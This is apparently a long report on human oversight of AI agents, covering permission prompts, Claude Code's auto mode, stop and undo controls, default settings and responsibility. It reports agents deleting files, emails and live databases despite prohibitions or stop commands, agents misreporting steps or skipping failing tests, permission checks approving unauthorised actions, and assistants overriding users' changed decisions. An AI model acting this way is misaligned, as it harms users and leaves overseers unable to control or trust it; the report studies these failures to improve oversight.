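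People in this experiment refused actions far more often than the testers in Anthropic's trial did, which may be partly because the prompts were few and described each action in plain language. But the actions in the two studies were so different that the refusal rates aren't comparable. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, most people allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, and many travellers would presumably be glad of that.

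Defenders of human review raise several objections to Anthropic's trial. The company was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a dangerous command threatened nothing they cared about, and some may have assumed that a test environment couldn't be harmed. People protecting their own files might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. A gap of 75 percentage points would probably remain after some correction for these factors, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often people protect their own work.

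A more basic objection is that a filter for harm can't determine whether the user wanted an action. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the checks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code with requests that deliberately left the limits of the task unclear. One request was to delete old experiment files, without saying whose. Under the benchmark's rules, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but it proposed deleting a colleague's and the check allowed it.

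Overall, the checks approved between 54% and 93% of actions that went beyond the user's authority. For 132 of those 143 actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had read stated the rule that the action broke. The researchers then put the same actions to the checks again, with and without a sentence stating the limits:

| Check | Unauthorised actions blocked: limits unstated | Limits stated | Authorised actions blocked: limits unstated | Limits stated |
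|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 33% | 92% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 8% | 74–80% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 20% | 80% | 29% | 2% |

Without the extra sentence, all three checks blocked authorised actions at least as readily as unauthorised ones. Stronger models didn't solve the problem. With a stronger model, Claude Code's check missed one unauthorised action instead of ten, but only because the model refused to give a verdict in the second stage, which counts as a block. The check also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

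Stating the limits also changed what the agents tried to do. In 384 new runs with the extra sentence, no agent proposed an unauthorised action. However, Yang and colleagues took these sentences from the benchmark's answer key, and real users would have to think of the limits themselves. A user who has already thought of them probably needs the check less.

The best argument for keeping people involved is that the user knows whose files the agent may delete, and the check lacks that information. Wu and colleagues found that developers most often step in because of this kind of problem. In their study, 65% said they intervened when an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 51% when it changed more than they had requested, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky command. But a prompt doesn't guarantee that users will apply what they know. If it shows a file's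 name but not its owner, they may approve a deletion they would otherwise reject.

The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because Anthropic itself says that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement" for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and that someone who really checks every action might be worse off with it.

### Saving prompts for the actions that matter

A middle course is to let routine actions through and ask only about those that are costly or hard to reverse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer whose attention runs out:

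reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of prompts so far and C is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 prompts. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per prompt until it reaches 20% at the 65th. On a set of 125 difficult actions, asking for approval of every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Asking about only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% through, even though some dangerous actions went ahead without a prompt.

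Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so the simulation shows only that more prompts can make people less safe. If Anthropic's testers are typical, real reviewers start from a much lower catch rate. On their figures, preventing fatigue might raise it from 5% to 17%, which is still poor. In Yan's experiment, cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 brought no improvement. Neither result rules out a benefit from asking very rarely, but the prompts themselves will probably need to improve too.

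In *Minimal Oversight*, Azevedo (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that review time should go where it improves the result most. A reviewer who keeps rechecking a reliable part of a program has less time for a fragile one. The checking rule gives a simple way to apply this, since a prompt saves p × d × L on average. The figures in the table below are invented. The household catches half of all mistakes (d = 0.5), and reading a prompt takes 25 cents' worth of its time.

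| Action | Chance that it is wrong (p) | Loss if it is (L) | Average saving from a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an insurer's website | 1% | $1 | half a cent |
| Save a draft email | 10% | $2 | 10 cents |
| Cancel the old policy | 5% | $200 | $5 |
| Pay for the new policy | 10% | $500 | $25 |

Only the last two prompts are worth the interruption. But if the payment prompt shows only a name and a price, and the household catches one mistake in fifty, the saving falls from $25 to $1. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly recommends putting review where it can change the outcome, but concedes that the benefit has not yet been demonstrated.

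Some proposals consider whether an action can be undone. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose stricter controls for sending an email than for drafting one, and *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts show how easily the user could recover from the action. Developers seem to want something similar. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to do so when instructions were ambiguous.

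Somebody still has to decide which actions count as risky. Turan had a language model play three reviewers and label the 125 actions as each one. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. Real people may disagree more or less, but one threshold is unlikely to suit everyone.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose grouping related actions so that the user can judge them together, and occasionally planting a known error to check whether the user still notices. Missing the error could be a sign that the user needs a break. They acknowledge that an employer could use such tests for surveillance. They didn't measure whether these methods help users catch more errors.

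For the insurance renewal, the assistant could read the email and collect the quotes, then stop once before paying. The prompt might read: "Pay $980 to a new insurer? Your present policy covers water damage. This one doesn't." That would probably be enough to keep the household from buying the wrong policy. It wouldn't catch the wrong age for the roof, because filling in a quote form is free and so wouldn't trigger a prompt. To catch that error, the payment prompt would also have to list the facts the insurer used to set its price.

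## Stopping, correcting and undoing the assistant's work

Users approve most of the permission prompts they see, and many actions never trigger one. Once the assistant starts work, users depend on being able to stop, correct or undo what it does.

### What a real override takes

A button marked "Stop" isn't enough to give users a real override. They have one only if four conditions hold:

1. They notice the problem in time.
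2. They know what to change.
3. They have a control that works.
4. Someone can still prevent or reverse the effect.

Each case in the table below meets all but one of the conditions. The two real cases come from *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 695 incidents from two public databases.

| Missing condition | Case |
|---|---|
| Noticing in time | Lovable, a tool that builds websites, wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked. Swapping the two outcomes would have fixed it, but nobody noticed, and more than 170 apps went online with the flaw. |
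| Knowing what to change | The household refuses a payment because something feels wrong, but hasn't realised that the policy leaves out water damage. |
| A working control | A Meta employee saw OpenClaw, an open-source agent, deleting her email. She told it to stop several times from her phone, but it carried on until she reached her computer and shut it down. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails. |
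| A reversible effect | The household spots the missing cover and presses stop just after the payment has gone through. The assistant stops at once, but the insurer has the money. |

The conditions overlap a little. If the insurer allowed free cancellation for two weeks, the household could notice the problem days later and still have time to cancel.

In the checking rule, d is the chance that a check finds an error and fixes it. The four conditions break d into parts. Suppose that a user notices 60% of errors, knows what to change in 70% of those cases, has a control that works 95% of the time, and can still reverse half of the effects:

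0.6 × 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.20

With these invented figures, a perfect stop button would raise d only to 21%, while making every effect reversible would double it to 40%.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends critically on how a company sets up the agent, not only on the model. In 60 of their 695 incidents, the failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop it. The agent was working largely on its own in 54 of those 60, compared with 242 of all 695. The incidents come from databases that rely on public reports, so these figures don't show how common such failures are.

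### The failures users report

The most useful control depends on what tends to go wrong. Mittal and colleagues drew the complaints from 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model identified 4,367 posts that described at least one failure. The researchers sorted the 23 kinds of failure into seven groups. The last column of the table is a rough judgement, not part of their study.

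| Group | Share of complaints | Example | Would a stop button help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor use of time and resources | 29.0% | The agent keeps running without getting anywhere | Often, because the user can see the lack of progress |
| Not following instructions or plans | 26.8% | The user approves a plan and the agent does something else | Yes, if the user is watching |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | The agent reports a step it never took | Rarely, because nothing looks wrong |
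| Wrong limits on its own authority | 15.7% | The agent takes a serious action without asking | Only if there is time |
| Poor social behaviour | 6.8% | The agent sounds surer than it should | Rarely |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | The agent reveals customers' names | Usually too late |
| Gaming the task | 1.9% | Asked to make failing tests pass, the agent skips them | Only if the user notices |

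Complaints about agents not following instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% of the total over the 18 months, while complaints about time and resources grew. Mittal and colleagues suggest that users have been giving agents larger tasks as models have got better at following instructions.

However, Reddit is a poor guide to how common each failure is. The number of complaints about a failure had almost no correlation (0.03) with the share of surveyed users who had experienced it. Users' memories are also unreliable, as only 36 of the 73 users described a specific failure when the researchers first asked for an example of their own.

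Users who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than users who had only found it plausible. Perhaps people learn what to look for. But users who missed a failure wouldn't have known they had experienced it, which would produce the same pattern.

Changing the agent's instructions was the most common long-term remedy, at 36% of those proposed. Instructions may not be enough for serious risks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe a case in which Replit's programming agent deleted a company's live database after the founder had told it not to change anything. They argue that an agent weighs a typed prohibition against its other instructions, so it can still do what was prohibited.

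### Interrupting and taking over

An interrupt should halt the agent's loop, and a stop button can do this through the harness. A typed "stop" is less reliable if the harness passes it to the model as an ordinary message, because the model then has to read it and comply. Neither method undoes actions the agent has already completed.

An interrupt prevents harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to halt the agent < time until the effect is permanent

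In another incident, an agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Even someone watching the trace would have had little chance of stopping it. Stopping an agent also may not stop the effects of its earlier actions. When an Australian telecoms company's bot sent technicians out by mistake, it kept sending more while staff tried to stop it, and halting it did not recall the technicians already on the road.

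Like a refused prompt, an interrupt contains no explanation of what was wrong. In one real session in *SWE-chat* (2026), a user asked an agent to update a README file, which describes a piece of software, but the agent started running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the original request word for word, which might work but gives the agent no new information.

If the user changes the request, the agent has to deal with whatever it has left half-done, such as a full shopping basket. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) describes a way to test this. Researchers let a web agent finish a task, then replay its actions up to a chosen point, insert a new message from the user, and let the agent continue.

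Taking over goes further, because the user does part of the work. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people each complete 20 web tasks with an agent they could pause or override. People stepped in to correct mistakes, break the agent out of loops and get past obstacles such as captchas. They also stepped in when they discovered a preference. Some, for example, hadn't thought to name a brand of toothpaste until they saw what the agent was doing.

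The researchers identified four styles of intervention among 20 people. Some rarely intervened, some stepped in late and finished the task themselves, some repeatedly swapped control with the agent, and some made short, early corrections and handed the task back. The sample is too small to show how common each style is.

Someone who takes over late may inherit an error they can't see. If the household takes over at the payment page, the wrong roof age is already in a form they never saw. Handing control back to the agent can also fail if it doesn't register what the user changed.

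Guo and colleagues trained models to predict when users would step in, and users rated agents with this ability 36.8% more useful. But the models predict when people usually intervene, which isn't always when they should. If most people overlook missing water cover, a model trained on their behaviour will learn to carry on.

### Correcting a step and rerunning from there

Users can correct some errors without stopping the whole task. If the family could edit the roof's age, the assistant could discard the quotes that depended on it and request new ones, while keeping the list of insurers and their preferences. This would be quicker than starting again and clearer than complaining about the final policy.

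For this to work, the software has to track which results depend on which facts. Otherwise the assistant might correct the age in its notes but still compare the old quotes. A rerun can also change steps that were right the first time, because a model's answers vary, and it can't withdraw forms that insurers have already received. No study found so far measures how well users correct an agent's work in this way.

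More often, users correct an assistant by telling it they have changed their minds. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tested whether assistants follow such a change after a long conversation. Over ten rounds, six models each discussed a manager's decision to remove an employee. The manager then asked for a letter or announcement that went against the direction of the conversation.

The models produced the document in 197 of 270 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced it in four of 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in all 45, though both now have successors. Of the 197 documents, 71 contained changes that the manager hadn't requested, such as an added apology. Without the earlier conversation, the five models that Yang could still test produced the document in all 130 runs.

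In another scenario, a founder who had been discussing a stock market listing decided to keep the company private and asked for an email to the board. The model carried out that decision in only nine of 90 responses. It withheld the email in 45 and wrote one announcing a pause or delay instead in 36.

Yang then studied what people do with such a letter. In an invented scenario, 360 people used a scripted assistant to write a letter supporting a start-up, then decided to withdraw their investment and asked for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment. Forty-five sent it, seven got it corrected and sent a cancellation, and eight sent nothing. When the assistant wrote the cancellation letter as asked, 53 of 60 people sent a cancellation.

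People who received the wrong letter were no more likely to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision. They couldn't edit the letter themselves, but they could request changes with a revision button. The assistant corrected the letter only if they said it should announce their exit, so people who commented only on tone or wording got a tidier version of the wrong letter.

It is less clear how many people the letter misled. Of the 45 who sent it, 34 later said they wanted a suspension and 11 said they wanted to cancel. Those 11 mismatches are weak evidence that people overlooked the change, because people's wishes also shifted when the assistant obeyed. In that group, 26 people ended up preferring a suspension and only seven had sent nothing, so at least 19 had sent a cancellation that no longer matched their stated wishes. The fall in letters that followed the original instruction,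 from 88% to 12%, is much stronger evidence that the assistant altered what people did.

People may correct an error only partly, even when they can see it and are free to change it. In an experiment by Goulas and colleagues, 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's exercise with five answers, each already marked correct or incorrect, and a proposed score of 5 out of 10. The fair score was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The teachers could enter any score.

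| Proposed score of 5 was | Average distance from fair score: "human" label | "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair score 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient (fair score 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the remaining error by 0.3 points, or 22%, when the score was too harsh. The label had no significant effect when the score was too lenient. A larger problem was that about half of the original three-point error remained on average, whether or not the score carried the AI label.

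The researchers attribute the effect of the label mainly to how able and responsible the grader seemed. Their account is hard to follow because they report in one place that the AI label raised teachers' view of the grader's ability, but in another that teachers thought human graders were more able in both versions. They also asked about these views after the teachers had chosen a score, so the answers can't show what caused the choice.

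### Rehearsing, delaying and undoing

Mittal and colleagues recommend interactive "dry runs" for important or vague tasks, where the user could preview the whole job and change it before the agent did anything real. They also want updates during the work to let the user step in, but they haven't tested either idea.

A rehearsal has to run somewhere without real effects, such as a sandbox, but Anthropic describes sandboxes as high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring. A rehearsal can also mislead if the real world behaves differently. The insurance assistant could rehearse filling in a form, but it couldn't learn the price without sending real details to an insurer.

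An assistant's action can be undone only if whatever is needed to reverse it still exists. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe how Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's entire drive partition while clearing one project's temporary files. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. In another case, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and couldn't restore the person's place.

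Some actions are impossible to undo completely, but a design can often put a reversible stage before them:

| Action | What gets in the way of undoing it | A safer sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Send an email | The recipient may have read it | Write a draft, then hold it for a few minutes before sending |
| Delete files | The storage may hold something else by then | Move them to a bin and empty it after a month |
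| Pay an insurer | The insurer decides whether to give a refund | Prepare the order and hold the payment |
| Cancel the old policy | The insurer may not offer it again | Confirm the new cover first |
| Share private details | Nobody can make the recipient forget them | Show exactly what the agent will send |

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the new policy is wrong, a mistake that would cost the household $500, and the assistant holds the payment for an hour. If the household has a 40% chance of looking and catching the mistake in that hour, the delay saves an average of $20. It saves nothing if nobody looks, and it could do harm if the old policy expires during the delay.

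Such delays needn't affect much of the work. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the tool calls made through Anthropic's public API were irreversible. That estimate relies on Claude's classification of individual calls, though, which often didn't show what would happen next.

Irreversible actions can upset users even when the work is good. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. In one, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student first. On a five-point scale, students rated their wish for the agent to ask before acting at 4.65 for this task, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the others. All 20 mentioned the missing confirmation, and 18 wanted a preview. One had told the agent to send the email but still thought it should have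 paused.

The researchers call it delegation regret when users regret that the agent acted without their authorisation, even if they think it did the job well. This also appeared in a scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file in their folder.

The study is weaker evidence that unauthorised action troubles people more than wrong output, because the researchers didn't introduce any wrong output for comparison. The email also got the lowest rating for success (3.70, against 4.30 or more for the other tasks), so disappointment with the writing may explain some of the lower trust. The researchers contrast the email with a higher-stakes check of a final assignment, but in that task the agent only identified the right file and didn't submit it. The study shows that these students wanted to see an email before it was sent, but not whether they would still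 read the preview after a hundred emails.

### Watching the work instead of approving each step

Anthropic argues that users don't need to approve every action as long as they are "in a position to intervene when it matters". Its usage data suggest that people move toward this approach as they gain experience with Claude Code. Newer users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work before Claude stops.

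Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. The Decoder, a technology news site, is more sceptical, emphasising that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still left more than nine turns in ten uninterrupted.

Part of the rise could be automatic, since someone who approves each step can refuse an action without interrupting. But if this were the whole explanation, users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns when approvals were off and only 1% when they were on:

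- New users: 20% × 21% + 80% × 1% = 5%
- Experienced users: 40% × 21% + 60% × 1% = 9%

A gap that large seems unlikely, so experienced users probably interrupt more for other reasons. They may be more alert, or they may give Claude harder tasks.

Users often interrupt for reasons that have little to do with catching errors. Claude classified 32% of interruptions as users supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% as responses to Claude being slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% as users already having enough help. A high interruption rate isn't necessarily a good sign. Among Anthropic staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

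In Anthropic's trial with a planted dangerous command, testers rarely refused the command at a prompt, but no comparable trial has measured how often people who are only watching would stop one. They might do better because they can see the agent drifting in the wrong direction over several steps, but they might also stop watching. Wang, Zhu and colleagues include the case of a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months. On his fatal trip, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time, despite repeated warnings.

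The length of the work also matters, because few people would watch a programming agent closely for 45 minutes. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, but in early January 2026 the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes.

Monitoring therefore seems better than constant approval for work that users can inspect and reverse later, such as edits to a draft. It is a poor safeguard against a deletion that takes nine seconds or a payment that goes through immediately, so the agent has to wait for approval before taking those actions.

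## Default settings and who is responsible for them

An agent waits for approval before making a payment only if someone has configured it to, and that person is often not the user. The developer chooses each setting's default value, the deployer may change or lock it, and the user can adjust any setting that remains unlocked.

### Which layer wins

The developer's layer has two parts. Training gives the model habits, such as asking before it spends money. Product defaults are starting values in the harness, such as whether payments wait for the user's approval. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that Claude Code, not the model, enforces permission rules. Typing "never touch my tax files" influences what Claude tries to do, but it doesn't restrict Claude's access to the files as a rule in the settings would. In auto mode, a classifier also checks the conversation for such limits,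 but it can lose one when Claude Code summarises a long session. Anthropic therefore recommends a rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

Claude Code is a good example because Anthropic publishes the order in which the layers apply. In Manual mode, it asks the user before most edits, commands and network requests. In auto mode, a classifier reviews these actions instead, and in bypass mode almost everything runs unchecked.

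A Claude Code session in the terminal starts in the mode the user names in the launch command. If the user names none, Claude Code checks its settings files, and if no file sets a mode, it uses Anthropic's built-in default, which is now auto mode. When settings conflict, Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* ranks the organisation's managed settings highest, followed in order by settings passed at launch, the user's private settings for the project, the settings the project's team shares, and the user's general settings.

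| What each party has set | How the session starts |
|---|---|
| Nobody has set anything | Auto |
| User's general settings: Manual | Manual |
| User's general settings: Manual; team's shared settings: accept file edits | File edits go ahead without a prompt |
| Organisation's default: Manual; user's launch command: auto | Auto |
| Organisation has disabled auto mode; user's launch command: auto | Manual |
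| Team's shared settings: bypass | Manual |

If an organisation makes Manual the default, employees can still launch in auto mode or switch to it with a keyboard shortcut. To prevent that, the organisation has to disable auto mode. The rule in the last row protects people who open a project somebody else wrote, because the project's files can't remove the checks on their computer.

For rules about particular actions, Claude Code instead combines the lists from all the files and checks prohibitions first, then rules that require a prompt, then permissions. An employee can therefore forbid what the employer allows, but can't allow what the employer forbids. Prohibitions apply even in bypass mode, but they have gaps. A rule against reading a file stops Claude's own file tools, but may not stop a script that opens the file itself.

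Anthropic's built-in default comes last in this order, since it applies only when nobody else has chosen. But Anthropic also set the order, decides which modes exist, and can turn auto mode off from its own servers.

### How users loosened the old default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026) describes the default at the time, which required approval before every file write and shell command, as "purposefully conservative". Many users relaxed this default. By June, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, about 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

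Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is practically the same thing. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all active users, which would mean almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, or only of users with a rule, which would mean about half did. The share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week, though new users with looser habits could account for some of that.

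Users can write a permission rule without delegating too much. Someone who has approved the same test command 200 times risks little by allowing it permanently. A rule that allows all Python programs is riskier because it also covers programs the agent hasn't written yet. The user is relying on familiar actions to judge how likely and how harmful an error in those programs would be.

Anthropic then made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans, starting on 14 August. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps, and by late November auto mode was the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Sessions still start in Manual for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health data.

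For some people, the new default is stricter than their previous settings because auto mode suspends the broadest allow-rules. But people who had set bypass mode as their default keep it unless they accept an offer to switch.

### Why the starting value matters

An option helps only the people who know about it, find it and understand what it does. The default applies to everyone else. Suppose an assistant has a setting that delays payments by an hour, and one user in ten changes it. Out of 1,000 users, 100 get the delay if the setting starts off and 900 get it if it starts on, even though the option is equally available in both cases.

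However, the June figures show that people don't always keep the defaults. They change a default that keeps interrupting them with prompts, and they may replace it with a much looser setting than they need, since a narrow rule stops only some of the prompts and a broad one stops nearly all of them.

People have much less reason to change a default that removes interruptions. Claude Code shows a notice the first time the new default starts a session in auto mode, but after that the user may never think about the setting. The menus also steer users towards auto mode. It is usually the first option when a user approves a plan, and prompts for shell commands in Manual mode offer to switch to it. Users will therefore probably keep auto mode as their default for longer than they kept Manual, including users it doesn't suit. No figures found so far show how many users have switched back.

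The household in the insurance example never decided that a note about flights should influence its choice of policy. The assistant's memory was on, and nobody had a reason to look at it.

### What a provider gains from the settings

Developers have commercial reasons to prefer some defaults. A company that sells an agent would want it to get more done, and Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). The comparison wasn't randomised, so auto mode may not have caused the difference.

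*Delegation and Oversight* (Caro-Burnett, 2026) models this kind of decision mathematically. A provider offers several products, each with a price, an autonomy ceiling (the largest share of a task the AI may take over) and a level of interface richness. A rich interface might include forms for specifying the task, activity logs and approval controls. Richer interfaces and higher ceilings cost the provider more.

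Users differ in readiness, x, which is how much they would gain from handing over a task if the AI made no errors. They know their own readiness, but the provider doesn't. The AI privately knows how reliable it is on the task at hand. If the user delegates a share q of the task, the expected payoffs are

user: (1 − q) + q × (x − e)

AI: q × (x − e)

Here e is the expected loss from errors, and the 1 is what the user gets from doing the whole task personally. The expected loss is

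e = 1 ÷ (κ × θ × I)

where κ is the general precision of the technology, θ is the AI's reliability on this task, and I is the richness of the interface.

The AI's payoff leaves out what the user could have achieved without it. It therefore offers to do the work whenever x − e is at least zero, while the user would want it to only when x − e is at least one. An invented example with x = 1.6 shows the gap:

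| AI's reliability on the task | Expected loss (e) | Value if delegated (x − e) | AI offers to do it | User would want it to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.2 | 1.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium | 0.8 | 0.8 | Yes | No |
| Low | 1.8 | −0.2 | No | No |

The user sees only whether the AI offers to do the work. If the three cases are equally likely, accepting an offer is worth 1.1 on average, slightly more than doing the work personally, so the user accepts and delegates as much as the ceiling allows. If the user could see the AI's reliability, they would delegate only in the first case and average 1.2 across the two cases in which the AI offers.

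Suppose the provider doubles the richness of the interface, which halves the expected losses. The values become 1.5, 1.2 and 0.7, and the AI offers to do the work in all three cases. The user's average, counting the tasks they do themselves, rises from 1.07 to 1.13. But they now hand over the least reliable work, which they would have preferred to keep.

In Caro-Burnett's main result, the most profitable range of products gives users with higher readiness at least as much autonomy and at least as rich an interface as users with lower readiness. For complex tasks, users with low readiness may get no product. The others each get a different product, except that those with the highest readiness may share one with full autonomy. The result assumes, among other things, that users with high readiness are at least as common as those with low readiness. As the technology becomes more precise, users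 tend to delegate more, and the provider may find it worthwhile to serve people with lower readiness.

The provider's interests partly match the user's, because people pay more for a product that serves them better. Their interests differ over the cheaper products. Suppose a provider has 100 basic and 200 premium subscribers, and raising the basic product's autonomy ceiling would let it charge each basic subscriber $4 more a month. The basic product would then be more tempting to premium subscribers, and the provider would have to cut the premium price by $3 a month to keep them. It would gain $400 and lose $600 a month, so it leaves the ceiling low, even though basic subscribers would pay for a higher one.

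The same reasoning can also be used to withhold parts of the interface, so people who are bad at delegating may get the fewest tools for supervising an agent, although they might need them most. But their agents also have less autonomy, which limits the harm.

A provider could also reward its AI for leaving work to the user when the user would do it better. Caro-Burnett points out that the AI might then do less while the user benefits more. A company that measures success by completed tasks would have little reason to try this.

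The evidence that real products follow the pattern is weak. Caro-Burnett scored 35 selected products and deployments with help from ChatGPT. The correlation between autonomy and interface richness was 0.55 across all 35 and 0.90 among the 14 general-purpose commercial ones.

The model also assumes that users know their own readiness and how reliable AIs tend to be, and that they choose a product deliberately. But many people in the experiments described earlier misjudged their assistant, and many users never choose their settings. The model treats a richer interface as reducing errors on average, so it can't distinguish a form that prevents mistakes from a log that helps users find them.

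### Who should answer for a missed mistake

If the household approves the wrong policy, it is easy to say that it should have read the prompt. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this kind of responsibility has fallen on people whom the products leave badly equipped for it. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Agents can take costly or irreversible actions, and nobody can test every possible sequence in advance, so somebody has to supervise them while they work.
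2. This job falls almost entirely on users, who are also trying to get their own work done.
3. Supervising well takes attention, an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing, and skill at the task itself.
4. Long use of agents weakens all of these, because people get less practice and less reason to stay alert.
5. Current products don't make up for the loss and may add to it.
6. Developers and deployers should therefore treat the needs of the person supervising as seriously as the agent's abilities.

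In support of the fifth step, they describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, a tired user's quick click counts as a sign of good work. The agent may then learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim, which makes the next user less careful. They present this as a risk and have not observed it.

The fourth step is the weakest. Mitchell and colleagues support it with research on older automation, users' own reports, and an early brain-activity study of people writing essays with AI, but ran no experiment of their own. In Anthropic's trial, testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but tiredness seems a more likely cause than lost skill. The conclusion doesn't really depend on this step, because the participants in Ma and colleagues' study who missed the label leakage may never have had the skill to find it.

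Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, reach a similar conclusion by another route:

1. A user who gives an agent a goal also hands over judgement about how to reach it. Mistakes can enter between the goal, the plan and the actions, and better agents will make fewer of them but not none.
2. To intervene usefully, a user has to know the agent's limits, see what it is doing and be able to control it.
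3. Developers mostly provide ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, because these are easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.
4. The user is then officially in charge but often can't prevent a failure.
5. When something goes wrong, the user risks taking the blame for other people's design decisions.
6. Developers and deployers should therefore share responsibility for making supervision possible.

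People in the fifth position are "moral crumple zones", a term Passi and Singh take from work by Madeleine Clare Elish. They absorb the blame when a system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash.

A case from their fieldwork in a biology laboratory supports the first two steps. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the result passed the automatic check. The researchers found the problem only when they examined how the agent had worked, and a pause button would not have helped. A single laboratory can't show how often this happens.

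The first time someone starts an interactive session with Claude Code's bypass mode enabled, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. If they accept, later sessions skip the dialog, so one click can cover months of work that the user knew nothing about when they accepted.

One defense of the developers is that users chose bypass mode in a quarter of sessions, and that programmers can run an agent in a container where it can't damage anything important, as Anthropic advises. This defense is fair when an experienced programmer lets an agent act without approval on a live customer database, but less convincing when people's only practical choice was between hundreds of uninformative prompts and none.

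Another reply is that people will adapt, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that agents act, whereas search engines return results for the user to judge, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than new ones, which is some evidence of adaptation. But people have also adapted by using the broad allow-rules, which is not reassuring.

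The best argument against relying on users to supervise AI assistants is that, if software catches far more dangerous commands than people do, it may be better to automate the checks than to train users to make them. Mitchell and colleagues discuss a stronger version, that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary, and answer that agents serving people with conflicting needs will always fail sometimes. For dangerous commands, the argument for automated checks seems stronger. But an automated check can't tell whether a household wanted water cover, so users still have to do some of the supervision.

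The proposed remedies also have problems. Mitchell and colleagues suggest enforced breaks, shifts, regular practice without AI, and supervision by people who don't benefit from the result. A hospital could do all of this, but a family renewing its insurance has no one else to take a shift. Passi and Singh want users to be able to click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a similar interface, and it didn't help people catch more errors.

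A sensible way to divide responsibility is to assign each mistake to whoever could have prevented it with the least effort. If a million households each spend 30 seconds finding out what a vague payment prompt leaves out, that takes more than 8,000 hours, while a developer could add the missing line once, so the developer should be responsible for the prompt. A deployer should be responsible for an instruction that hides competitors' policies, because users can't see that instruction. Only the household knows that it has a new roof, so it should correct the roof's age, provided that somebody shows it the figure in time.

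### What developers' own rules ask for

The leading developers publish commitments on users' independence. OpenAI's Model Spec aims to maximise users' autonomy and their ability to customise the assistant, as far as that is safe and feasible. The October 2025 version also has a section meant to discourage isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant, which is a different problem from accepting an insurance policy without reading it. OpenAI has since updated the document.

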